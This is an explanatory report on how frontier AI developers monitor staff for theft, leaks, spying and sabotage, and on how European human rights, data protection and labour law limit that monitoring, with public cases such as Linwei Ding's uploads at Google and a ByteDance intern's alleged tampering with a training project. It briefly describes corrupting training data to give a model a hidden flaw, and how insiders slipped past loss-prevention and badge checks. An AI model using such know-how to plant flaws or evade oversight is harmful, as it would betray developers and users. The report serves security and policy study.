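# Insider threat monitoring at frontier AI developers under European workplace privacy law

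## What AI developers protect, and which European rules apply to watching staff

Insider threat monitoring means recording and analysing what an organisation's own people do, in order to catch or deter theft, leaks, spying and sabotage. Banks, arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies have long done this, and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now do it too. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, a job advertisement that was online in September 2026, describes work on threats ranging from abuse of access and theft of intellectual property to new risks inside AI infrastructure.

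The same companies also employ people in Europe, where human rights, data protection and labour law all limit what an employer may record about its staff. These limits are strictest when an employer monitors how a person behaves rather than who opened a particular protected system. How much behaviour a developer needs to monitor depends on what it is trying to protect.

### Weights, code and ideas

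Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the product of the computing time, data and algorithmic work that make AI development expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal.

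Stealing a frontier model's weights means moving a file that is terabytes in size, and RAND expected these files to grow. A single terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit office connection but under fifteen minutes over a 10-gigabit data centre link, so the size helps only a defender who measures or caps outgoing traffic. It also helps the defender that few people need to read the file. Most staff who use a model can do so through an interface that returns its answers without exposing the weights.

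Training code, the programs that prepare the data and run the training across thousands of chips, is harder to guard. Engineers routinely copy it from a shared repository to their own machines, and it is small enough to fit on a memory stick. Logs record when an engineer copies the repository, but the same engineer has probably copied it before for legitimate work, so a log entry alone is weak evidence of theft.

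Research ideas can leak without anyone copying a file. An idea might be the trick that made a training run work, or the news that an approach failed, which could save a rival months. RAND put architecture in this class because it is compact enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and far more people have to know it than ever need to touch the weights. Such ideas leak through conversation, whether in a job interview, over dinner or in a meeting that someone overhears. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reported on an engineer, who is presumed innocent, charged over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. OpenAI says that nobody took weights, source code or customer data, in which case a log of file access would have shown nothing unusual.

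### Insiders and the harm they do

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes employees, contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left. For years, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) counted people as insiders only if they exploited their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes or intended to, but it has since revised that wording. Under the broader definition, a programme to monitor insiders covers the whole workforce, nearly all of whom will never do anything wrong.

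Insider threat is the risk that an insider causes harm, either deliberately or through carelessness. CISA's examples of carelessness include losing a storage device and sending a sensitive document to a competitor by mistyping an email address. NPSA's *Be Insider Risk Ready* (2023) also counts unintentional acts as insider events. Deliberate harm takes four main forms at an AI developer.

- Theft is taking a copy of something that belongs to the employer. CISA counts it as theft even when the idea was the thief's own to begin with, an awkward rule for researchers who move between rival companies and bring their thinking with them.
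- Leaking is passing protected information to people with no right to it, such as journalists or the public. The leaker need not gain anything, and the law protects some disclosures as whistleblowing.
- Spying is covert collection on behalf of someone else, usually a foreign government or a competitor. A spy has reason to stay in the job for years and to look normal.
- Sabotage is deliberate damage. CISA's examples include deleting code. In AI development it could also mean corrupting training data so that a model comes out worse, or comes out with a hidden flaw. Nothing leaves the building, so software that inspects outgoing files will miss it.

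Not all security bodies separate theft from leaking. The NPSA puts disclosure and theft of information in a single category, alongside categories for sabotage, letting outsiders in, corrupting a process (mostly fraud) and violence. A European employer has reason to keep theft and leaking separate, because the purpose of monitoring limits how far it can go. Fear that someone will copy the model weights is a good reason to log every access to them, but a poor reason to search staff messages for whoever spoke to a reporter.

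### Monitoring an asset, a person or a message

Asset monitoring records what happens to a protected asset. The basic tool is the access log, which shows which account accessed which system or file, and when. An employee appears in the log only when they access the asset.

Behavioural monitoring continuously or systematically records how a person works, communicates or moves, including when they log in, which programs they use, which websites they visit and which doors they open with a badge. Behaviour analytics software learns each account's normal pattern from this data and scores deviations from it.

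Content monitoring examines what people write and say. It includes reading emails and chats, recording calls, and using data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing files or messages and blocks or reports protected material.

In its recruitment notice *Insider Risk Detection Engineer*, OpenAI asks for someone to detect unauthorised access patterns, anomalous user behaviour and data leaving its systems, and to run its data loss prevention controls. The notice also lists the usual monitoring tools: a central system that collects logs from across the company, endpoint detection (software on a work device that records running programs and connections and raises security alerts), and behaviour analytics.

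The same data can serve more than one of these purposes, which causes much of the legal difficulty. If a company keeps the access log for its model weights for a month and opens it only after an alarm, the log concerns an asset. If the company keeps the log for a year, joins it to badge records and log-in times, and sorts the result by employee, it has something close to a daily record of each person's working life. Security products raise the same problem, since endpoint detection finds malicious software by recording what employees run, and data loss prevention protects assets by reading content. A court or regulator will therefore care less about a product's name than about what the employer collects, how long it keeps the data, and who looks at it.

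Asset monitoring works well for model weights, because the file is huge and few people need it. It works less well for code, and employers tend to add endpoint detection and data loss prevention. It is nearly useless for ideas. Only monitoring of behaviour or content might catch someone passing on an idea, and even that fails if they do it in a conversation away from work.

### The layers of law

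Several layers of European law govern how employers monitor their staff, and more than one usually applies to the same employee. There is no general ban on monitoring.

1. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, including at work. It binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, Britain and Switzerland among them, and does not bind private companies directly. An employee therefore goes to the national courts first, and can then complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that those courts failed to strike a fair balance with the employer.
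2. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies when an employer processes information about identifiable people, and an access log with account names in it qualifies. National data protection authorities enforce it, national courts hear claims under it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg gives the binding interpretation.
3. National labour law governs, among other things, what an employer must tell staff, and whether it must consult a works council (a body elected by staff) or obtain its agreement. Labour courts and tribunals apply it, and the GDPR leaves countries room to write more specific rules for employment.
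4. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, enforces it, while employment tribunals and the ordinary courts hear disputes and take Article 8 into account under the Human Rights Act 1998.
5. Switzerland, which has never belonged to the EU, has its own data protection act under a federal commissioner, the FDPIC. Its employment rules are a matter for cantonal labour inspectorates and the civil courts, with the Federal Supreme Court at the top.

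The Convention, the GDPR and German labour law all protect an engineer in Munich, and an employer can comply with one of them and still break another.

Most of these regimes essentially require monitoring to be proportionate. The employer must have a legitimate aim, the measure must serve that aim, no less intrusive measure may serve it as well, and the benefit must justify the harm to the people affected. Logging access to model weights meets these conditions far more easily than recording every employee's screen, although both might catch the same thief.

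Switzerland comes closest to prohibiting staff monitoring. According to the Swiss data protection authority (FDPIC), employers may not use surveillance systems to monitor how staff behave, but may use them for other reasons, such as safety, if they respect employees' health and freedom of movement. Houdrouge and Kruglak (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, add that the Federal Supreme Court requires even permitted systems to be proportionate and known to staff. EU law contains one outright but narrow ban. Under the 2024 AI Act, employers may not use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

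### Where the developers' staff are

In May, Anthropic (2026) listed its European offices as London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich, with Milan to follow. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had offices in London, Paris, Brussels and Munich. Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* reports that the company also has its EU headquarters in Ireland, where it employs more than 120 people. Google DeepMind's careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, lists London, Paris and Zurich, but not Dublin or Munich.

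Job openings roughly show what work people do in each place, but not how many people do it. The table draws on Anthropic's *Join our team* page and the Google DeepMind job board as of April 2026, and on OpenAI's careers page as of June.

| City | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Law in addition to Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Model training, safety research, sales | Training systems, infrastructure, customer engineering | Office listed | UK GDPR, British employment law |
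| Dublin | Finance, support, sales | Support, customer engineering, privacy software | None listed | GDPR, Irish employment law |
| Paris | Sales, customer engineering | Customer engineering | Research | GDPR, French labour law |
| Munich | Sales, customer engineering | Customer engineering | None listed | GDPR, German labour law |
| Zurich | Model training | One post, also open to London and Munich | Research | Swiss data protection and employment law |

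The only source for OpenAI's Zurich entry is a job advertisement, *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, which does not establish that the company has an office there. The evidence for its London research presence is stronger. Bowden (2026), in *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*, reported 30 researchers in the city in February and plans for the company's largest research centre outside the United States.

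The office's location matters because most employment protection depends on where the employee works. Under EU rules on cross-border contracts, an employer may choose Californian law for a contract, but that choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works. The GDPR also applies to monitoring of staff at an EU office when the computers and analysts are elsewhere. OpenAI based its insider threat post in the United States, but European law applies if that team reviews the logs of a colleague in Munich.

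The location of a company's EU headquarters usually determines which data protection regulator is responsible for it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023). OpenAI's is in Dublin, and Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) places Anthropic's there too, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the natural candidate for both companies. But the GDPR lets a local authority handle a matter that concerns only an office in its own country, as monitoring in Munich might. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, also concluded in 2024 that a headquarters counts for this purpose only if it makes the decisions about the data and can have them carried out. If the decisions about monitoring staff are made in San Francisco, the companies may have to answer to each national regulator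 separately.

In *EMEA Security Operations Coordinator*, an advertisement for a physical security post, Anthropic says it wants standard protocols across its offices that still meet "varying European regulatory requirements", and it prefers candidates who know how privacy rules differ by country. The way it divides work among those offices makes standardising harder. Anthropic recruits model trainers for London and Zurich and mainly commercial staff for Munich, so some of its European employees closest to the weights probably work under the Swiss rule against behavioural monitoring. A single monitoring system for all five cities would have to comply with that rule, and Anthropic would also need the agreement of the works council in Munich if staff there have elected one.

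## Cases of theft, spying and sabotage by insiders

Few cases of insiders harming AI companies are public, and most involve documents about chips or devices. The most detailed is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential documents to a personal account for about a year while Google was logging activity on his work laptop.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that coordinates it and the models it supports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF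 files and uploaded them to a personal Google account.

The Wire China, a news magazine that followed the trial, reported that a former Google engineer uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded nearly 600 documents by July. He continued until the following spring, copying more than 14,000 pages in all. More than 2,000 of them contained trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not model weights.

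Google had data loss prevention software that should have caught the uploads. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the software relied on contextual markings, such as the author's Google identifier or the internal folder a document came from. Ding's copying and pasting removed these markings. The volume of data also made detection harder. One Google system recorded about three trillion data points of staff activity a day, and another tracked six million upload and download events.

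Meanwhile, Ding accepted a post in mid-2022 as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up. He resigned in April 2023 and founded his own company, telling investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late November 2023 he presented the company on stage in Beijing, with slides that mentioned his Google experience.

A few days later, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files from his work computer to his personal storage. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December, while he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed an affidavit saying that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator then closed the case, unaware that Ding had already uploaded thousands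 of other pages. Before the end of the month, Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer and resigned.

Two days after the resignation, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, and its investigators found the uploads in his logs. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge. Half an hour before Google locked his laptop, he deleted thousands of PDF files from it, and the logs recorded the deletions. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

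Ding had also given his badge to an intern, who scanned it at the office while he was away so that he appeared to be at work. His laptop's network address placed him in China, but Google did not spot the mismatch.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

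On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding was also fined $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since put sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

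The prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone or reopened them after uploading them. The verdict established theft, but nobody has proved that he was a spy.

### The Google chip engineers

In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and with obstructing justice. Two are sisters who worked at Google. The third is the elder sister's husband, who worked at another technology company. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

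The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* sets out the allegations. While at Google, the elder sister sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform, into channels named after the three defendants. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed an affidavit saying that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside Google. The younger sister copied internal files to a USB drive before she left the company. Google's systems detected this too, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets to Send to Iran*, and she signed an affidavit saying that she had deleted the files and sent them to nobody.

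Prosecutors say the couple kept opening Google files stored on their personal devices and looked up how long a phone company keeps messages. Over several months they also photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and from the husband's employer. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, the elder sister allegedly took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen. A device associated with her later opened the pictures in Iran. It was not clear who in Iran, if anyone, received the information, according to AFP's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran* (2026).

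A Google spokesperson said routine security monitoring uncovered the alleged theft, according to KTVU's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets* (2026). The monitoring caught files leaving the network, but it could not have caught the photographs, because data loss prevention software cannot detect an employee photographing a screen with a phone.

### Departing staff at Apple and OpenAI

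Employees who move to a competitor are a more ordinary risk. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two of its employees, both formerly at Apple, over trade secrets for consumer hardware. According to *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), Apple alleges that an electrical engineer who had worked there for eight years kept at least one work laptop when he joined OpenAI in January. He allegedly used a flaw in Apple's login system to get back into its network and download dozens of files on unreleased products. Apple also alleges that he got in through the work computer of a colleague who was still at Apple and later joined OpenAI.

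The other employee, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had worked at Apple for about 25 years. Apple alleges that he drew confidential information out of job applicants, asked some to bring in prototypes, and told recruits not to reveal where they were going so they could stay at Apple longer. OpenAI disputes Apple's account and says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

Apple's evidence includes messages sent on devices it had issued, and Apple says it can see only what is on those devices. It was already investigating when it wrote to OpenAI in February, but it is unclear what first made it suspicious. If the allegations about the laptop are true, Apple could have closed off that route without reading anyone's messages, by recovering the machine or blocking it from the network when the engineer left.

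In October OpenAI made a similar allegation in a court filing about a man who had left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and returned to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased product to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day. Apple says it found no OpenAI files on its servers and no evidence for the claims.

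Neither company has proved its case. OpenAI has agreed not to use the alleged Apple secrets while the lawsuit continues, and experts will make forensic copies of the devices of 14 staff who may hold Apple data. The trial will probably begin in October 2027.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

The only reported sabotage of AI training in this group comes from China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleges he tampered with the code of an internal model training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. A Beijing court had accepted the case by late November 2024, according to the South China Morning Post.

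Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2024) described social media allegations that an intern had planted malicious code in a cluster of processors and caused losses of up to $10 million. In some versions, he then attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. ByteDance says the interference affected a research project in its commercial technology team but no official projects or other business, and it is claiming damages far below $10 million.

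Engineers can mistake this kind of tampering for an ordinary bug, so it may go unnoticed for weeks. If, as ByteDance alleges, the intern interfered with a project he already had access to, he also did not need to get in secretly.

### A conviction in the Netherlands

In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked for ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and for the chipmaker NXP. Pavliuk and Mazurenko (2025), in *Dutch court sentences Russian spy to three years in prison*, reported that he regularly copied confidential files from the companies' servers between 2021 and 2024. The court concluded that he did not need the information on chip production for his work.

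A former ASML employee shared files with a person in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). The court convicted him of breaching EU sanctions and of an offence involving company information. It acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks and, the Associated Press (2025) reported, of taking payment. Prosecutors had asked for four years. He received three, partly because there was no proof that he acted for money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment*.

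Employers can see this kind of copying in their server logs, but a log entry looks suspicious only to someone who knows what the employee's job requires. It is unclear what first exposed him.

### What exposed each case

The table adds the OpenAI recording-device case to the six above.

| Case | What the insider did, or allegedly did | What exposed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Uploaded confidential documents to a personal account, 2022–23 | Outside tip, after Google had closed an inquiry into a smaller upload | Convicted of trade secret theft; appealing |
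| Chip engineers, Google | Sent files to a messaging platform, copied others to a USB drive, photographed screens | File transfer alert | Charged |
| Former Apple staff now at OpenAI | Downloaded files after leaving; drew secrets out of applicants | Unclear | Civil suit; OpenAI disputes it |
| Former OpenAI employee now at Apple | Sent more than 100 files to personal accounts | Unclear | Allegation in a court filing; Apple denies it |
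| Intern, ByteDance | Tampered with a training project, June–July 2024 | Unclear | Dismissed and sued |
| Engineer, ASML and NXP | Copied server files and shared them with a person in Russia | Unclear | Three years in prison |
| Engineer, OpenAI | Hid a recording device in a conference room | Discovery of the device | Charged |

Of the people in the table, only the Google chip engineers were clearly caught through records of file transfers. Similar records gave Google its first chance to stop Ding, but he was caught only because an outsider spoke up. There is no public sign that behaviour analytics exposed anyone in the table, although Google's "routine security monitoring" could include it.

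In six of the seven cases, the insider did or allegedly did something that an ordinary company system log can record, by uploading, downloading or copying files or by changing code. The exception is the case of the recording device. Behaviour analytics would probably have missed it too, because the software scores what people do on computers. None of the seven is therefore a clear example of harm that only behavioural monitoring could have caught. That judgement benefits from hindsight, because Ding opened documents that his job entitled him to open, and his uploads looked suspicious only when viewed together.

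The best argument for behavioural monitoring is the mismatch between Ding's badge and laptop records. Software that compared them might have flagged him in December 2023, about seven months after the main series of uploads ended but before he downloaded the documents to his own computer. It would also have flagged innocent colleagues, since staff often scanned badges for one another after Google told them to return to the office in 2023, according to the intern's testimony.

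Google's larger failure was that it did not properly follow up on what it already knew. It detected suspicious copying by Ding and both sisters, and each time it obtained a signed statement. Ding's was false, and prosecutors say the sisters' were too. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threat had been "horrific". A search of Ding's logs in early December would have found his earlier uploads, since a search three weeks later did. Such a search examines one person for a specific reason, which is easier to defend under European law than continuous analysis of the whole workforce.

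The same search depended on old data. Ding's main uploads ended in spring 2023 and Google searched his logs in late December, so a company that deleted such logs after six months would have lost the record of the uploads. European employers have to justify how long they keep data about staff. Ding's case is a good argument for keeping transfer logs for longer than a few months, but a much weaker one for keeping badge or screen records that long.

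### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to support any rate or percentage. Five arose at American companies, and five rest on allegations that no court has upheld. In all seven, somebody was caught or accused. Ding advertised his Google experience to a room of investors, and Eftimiades said he had seen similar but less blatant conduct in other cases. A careful spy would not have done that, and would be less likely to appear in this list. Companies may also settle some cases quietly to avoid publicity. These cases therefore cannot show how many insiders escape detection, or how many of them more monitoring would catch.

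No employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, the theft that developers fear most. The closest report concerns access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor in April 2026, but being able to use a model does not mean having a copy of its weights. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes application would not have worked for terabytes of weights. The cases of document theft are therefore weak evidence on whether protecting weights requires behavioural monitoring. They are more relevant to protecting code, chip designs and research notes.

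RAND's 2024 study of model weight security describes 38 ways of attacking an AI developer, including bribing staff, extorting them and placing a spy through recruitment. It estimates how likely each is to succeed for attackers of differing ability, but does not settle how insiders rank against outside hackers. The estimates rest on expert judgement because there are no publicly known thefts of frontier weights to count. They are a reason to take insiders seriously, but a European employer cannot use them to work out how likely it is that one of its staff is a thief.

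## What monitoring tools collect and how often they are right

A monitoring tool can miss a thief or flag an innocent employee. Because few employees are thieves, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones even when a tool is fairly accurate. Tools also differ in what they record about innocent employees, from a list of the files they opened to a video of everything on their screens.

### Access logs, work devices and outgoing files

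An access log entry usually records only the account, the file, the time and the action, such as reading or copying. Software can check the entries against a simple rule, such as raising an alert when an account outside an approved list reads the model weights. An analyst then looks up whose account it is. For an innocent engineer, the log of a single weight store shows only that she did her job, and when. A log covering every document in the company shows much more, including which colleagues' projects interest her and whether she has read the parental leave policy or the guidance on making a complaint.

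Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) write in *Facade*, a paper on the behaviour analytics system that Google uses on its own workforce, that well-tuned rules detect known tactics with excellent accuracy. But tactics, internal systems and access rights change too quickly for anyone to write rules that cover everything.

Endpoint detection collects more, because it runs on the device itself. It compares the programs, file changes and connections it finds with patterns typical of an attack. The analyst sees an alert and the chain of events behind it. On a server, that chain may reveal almost nothing about anyone. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found internal network addresses and file names but no personal information in alerts from a real corporation's servers. On a laptop, the same kind of software can show that the user plays games at lunchtime or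 has installed an app for managing diabetes.

Security teams already receive many false alerts from tools that watch machines and networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites figures for teams that get at least 14 alerts an hour, of which 52% are false and 64% redundant.

Data loss prevention tools scan the content of outgoing emails, uploads, print jobs and copies to USB drives for keywords, labels or other signs of protected material. The analyst typically sees the sender, the destination and the file or passage that matched. If the match is wrong, the analyst may read something private, such as an employee's letter to her landlord. The tools also miss material that no longer carries the expected signs, as happened at Google when Linwei Ding pasted documents into a notes application.

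### Badges and cameras

A badge reader records a card, a door and a time. Software can total the hours a person spends in the building or look for implausible combinations, such as one person's badge in California and laptop in China. The analyst sees a timeline of doors, which can also show which innocent staff arrive late, go to the prayer room or were in the same meeting room as the works council.

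A door access record identifies the card used, so it names the wrong person when a colleague borrows a card and misses anyone who follows through a door held open. Camera footage can correct these errors, but it also captures faces, visitors and visible disabilities. Neither source shows what anyone copied from a computer, though a camera could show who carried a recording device into a conference room, which a computer log would not.

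### How behaviour analytics works

Behaviour analytics software takes in the records that the other tools produce and works out a baseline of normal activity for each account. It then gives new activity an anomaly score, which measures how far the activity is from the baseline, and alerts an analyst if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an engineer usually opens about 40 files a day, give or take 10, and one day she opens 90. A simple score divides the difference from her average by the usual variation, which gives (90 − 40) ÷ 10 = 5. If the alert threshold is 4, the tool flags her, whether she is stealing files or preparing for an audit. Commercial products use similar triggers. Texas A&M's *Insider Risk Management*, a page about the Microsoft software that the university offers, gives the example of a user who suddenly downloads ten times their normal volume of files.

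Researchers often replace the average with a neural network. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, divide each employee's record into windows of a day or more, then into shorter slots, and count log-ins, file accesses, emails, web visits and device use in each slot. They train the network on normal periods only to compress these counts and rebuild them. The network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. Most slots are empty, and they found that short attacks stood out mainly because of activity in slots that are normally empty. Longer attacks also stood out by the volume of activity. A new parent who starts working at midnight would produce the same signal as a short attack.

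Google's Facade, in use since 2018, compares employees with their colleagues. For each document, database table or internal website, it uses the history of who has opened that resource. For each employee, it uses job type, length of service and the people they meet, exchange code reviews with, or share a manager or cost centre with. An employee's access to a resource gets a high score when the people who normally open it have little to do with the people the employee works with.

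Google has too few known insider cases to train such a system on, so its engineers made artificial ones. They took a year of real activity, about 10 billion events after simplification, and shuffled it so that Alice appears to open Bob's files. The model learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to ranking events by a quantity called lift:

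lift = P(a, c) ÷ (P(a) × P(c))

Here *a* is the kind of resource, *c* is the kind of employee, and P is how often each occurs. Suppose chip designs account for 1% of all file openings and sales staff for 10%. If job and file were unrelated, 0.1% of openings would be a salesperson opening a chip design. If the real figure is 0.001%, the lift is 0.001% / 0.1% = 0.01, and the event is suspicious. The score measures how surprising an event is, not how likely it is to be theft.

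Facade then cuts the number of alerts. It discards an unusual event if several people in similar roles did something similar at about the same time, since they probably had a business reason. It also groups each person's activity over the past week, so a hundred near-identical page requests count roughly once. Analysts see a ranked list of people, with each person's suspicious activity sorted into these groups.

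Google leaves file contents, private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing out of the calculation. It also checks whether the final results over-represent certain categories of employee. The remaining data still provide a daily map of who everyone at the company works with.

### What commercial products add

*Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, examines the documentation and marketing of products from Microsoft and the security company Forcepoint. The products can analyze data on file access, web searches, emails, chats, calls, badge records and performance reviews. Forcepoint said its software could assess whether an employee was in financial distress or planning to leave. Microsoft suggested paying attention to staff who had received poor reviews or been passed over for promotion. The study describes what vendors offered,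 based on their own material, and covers Forcepoint's products only as they stood until late 2023. It does not measure how many employers use these features.

Most people with a bad review or money trouble steal nothing, but this kind of software still reveals their problems to an analyst. An employer can also use it against staff for other reasons. Christl reproduces a 2020 Amazon job advertisement for an intelligence analyst whose topics would include "labor organizing threats against the company". Amazon removed the phrase after Christl publicised it.

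Which alerts analysts see depends on settings that the employer chooses. According to Microsoft's documentation, some activity in its product raises an employee's risk score without creating an alert, because the score stays below a minimum. Unusual downloads can boost the score. Microsoft also helps customers adjust the thresholds so that they receive neither too few nor too many alerts. The threshold therefore depends partly on how many alerts the security team can handle, and a high score does not mean that the employee is probably guilty.

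Employers can hide names behind pseudonyms until an investigator needs them, but some exports restore the names, according to Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*. What people write can also identify them. itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management* reproduces a notice that analysts will be able to view what pseudonymous users type into AI tools, with the feature on by default. Staff at an AI developer consult such tools about their own research, so a few messages would often be enough to identify the author.

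### Keystrokes, screens and personality

Keystroke and screen recording collects nearly everything a person does on a computer. The software may capture the keys pressed, the contents of the clipboard and video of the screen, continuously or after a trigger. An analyst replays the recording, so the software need not compute anything. Forcepoint advertised an "over-the-shoulder view" of the employee's computer. Besides work, the recording may contain passwords, a message to a partner or a sentence the employee typed and deleted.

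Screen recording helps most when an analyst already suspects someone and wants to know what happened. It does little to find an unknown thief in a large workforce, because a person or program still has to choose which recordings to watch. Behaviour analytics software often selects them, so its false alarms can lead analysts to watch the screens of innocent employees.

Personality and stress screening assesses what employees are like rather than what they do. It may use questionnaires, personnel records or the tone of messages, and it produces a score or a label. Christl found that IBM's communication monitoring software was advertised as able to assess "emotions". Such screening may make an innocent employee who is grieving or ill look like a possible saboteur to the analyst.

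The Carnegie Mellon CERT dataset, which most research on insider detection uses, gives each of its fictional employees a score for the "Big Five" personality traits, as *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) describes. A detector that benefits from those scores has learnt how the makers of the dataset linked personality to crime, which is weak evidence that personality scores help identify real thieves.

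### Test results on simulated companies

Researchers test detectors on simulated employees because companies rarely publish their staff's logs. The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected more than 1,000 real insider cases, but its public datasets are simulated. The popular version r4.2 covers 1,000 employees over 17 months, of whom 70 (7%) are malicious, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). Almost any detector would look useful with a share that high, and the share at an AI developer is presumably much lower.

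Flynt (2026) reports in *OrgForge-IT* that *User-Based Sequential Modeling* reached 96.61% accuracy on several CERT releases combined. That figure does not show how many malicious people the tool caught, because accuracy also counts the innocent people it correctly ignored. In a company with 3 malicious people among 3,000, a tool that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate.

Other CERT results show how much work false alarms would create. *ADSAGE* (2020) identified the best published result at the time, which found 86% of threats but wrongly flagged 20% of normal activity, or 200,000 false alarms for every million normal records. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) cut false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to about 6 by requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alert. Another method in the same comparison produced only 0.42 false alarms a day but found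 almost no attackers. The 2026 paper wrongly describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

These figures probably understate false alarms in a real company. The CERT team generated normal behaviour by random sampling, which Kantchelian and colleagues argue makes it far more predictable than real office life. Beadles and Cain note that the CERT team warned against treating synthetic data as a direct stand-in for operational use.

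To test how much the choice of data matters, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, had language models play the staff of three 20-person companies for a month, including insiders who carried out 15 kinds of attack. Five security experts then rated samples of the resulting logs, CERT, and logs from a real competition between student teams for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulated companies' logs scored 4.20, CERT 1.78 and the competition logs 4.25. The experts' main complaint about CERT was that its content was random and nearly meaningless.

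The researchers also ran four existing detectors on both sets and measured their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of alerts that are right with the share of attacks found. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the simulated companies. When trained on CERT and tested on the simulated companies, three of the four labelled everything an attack.

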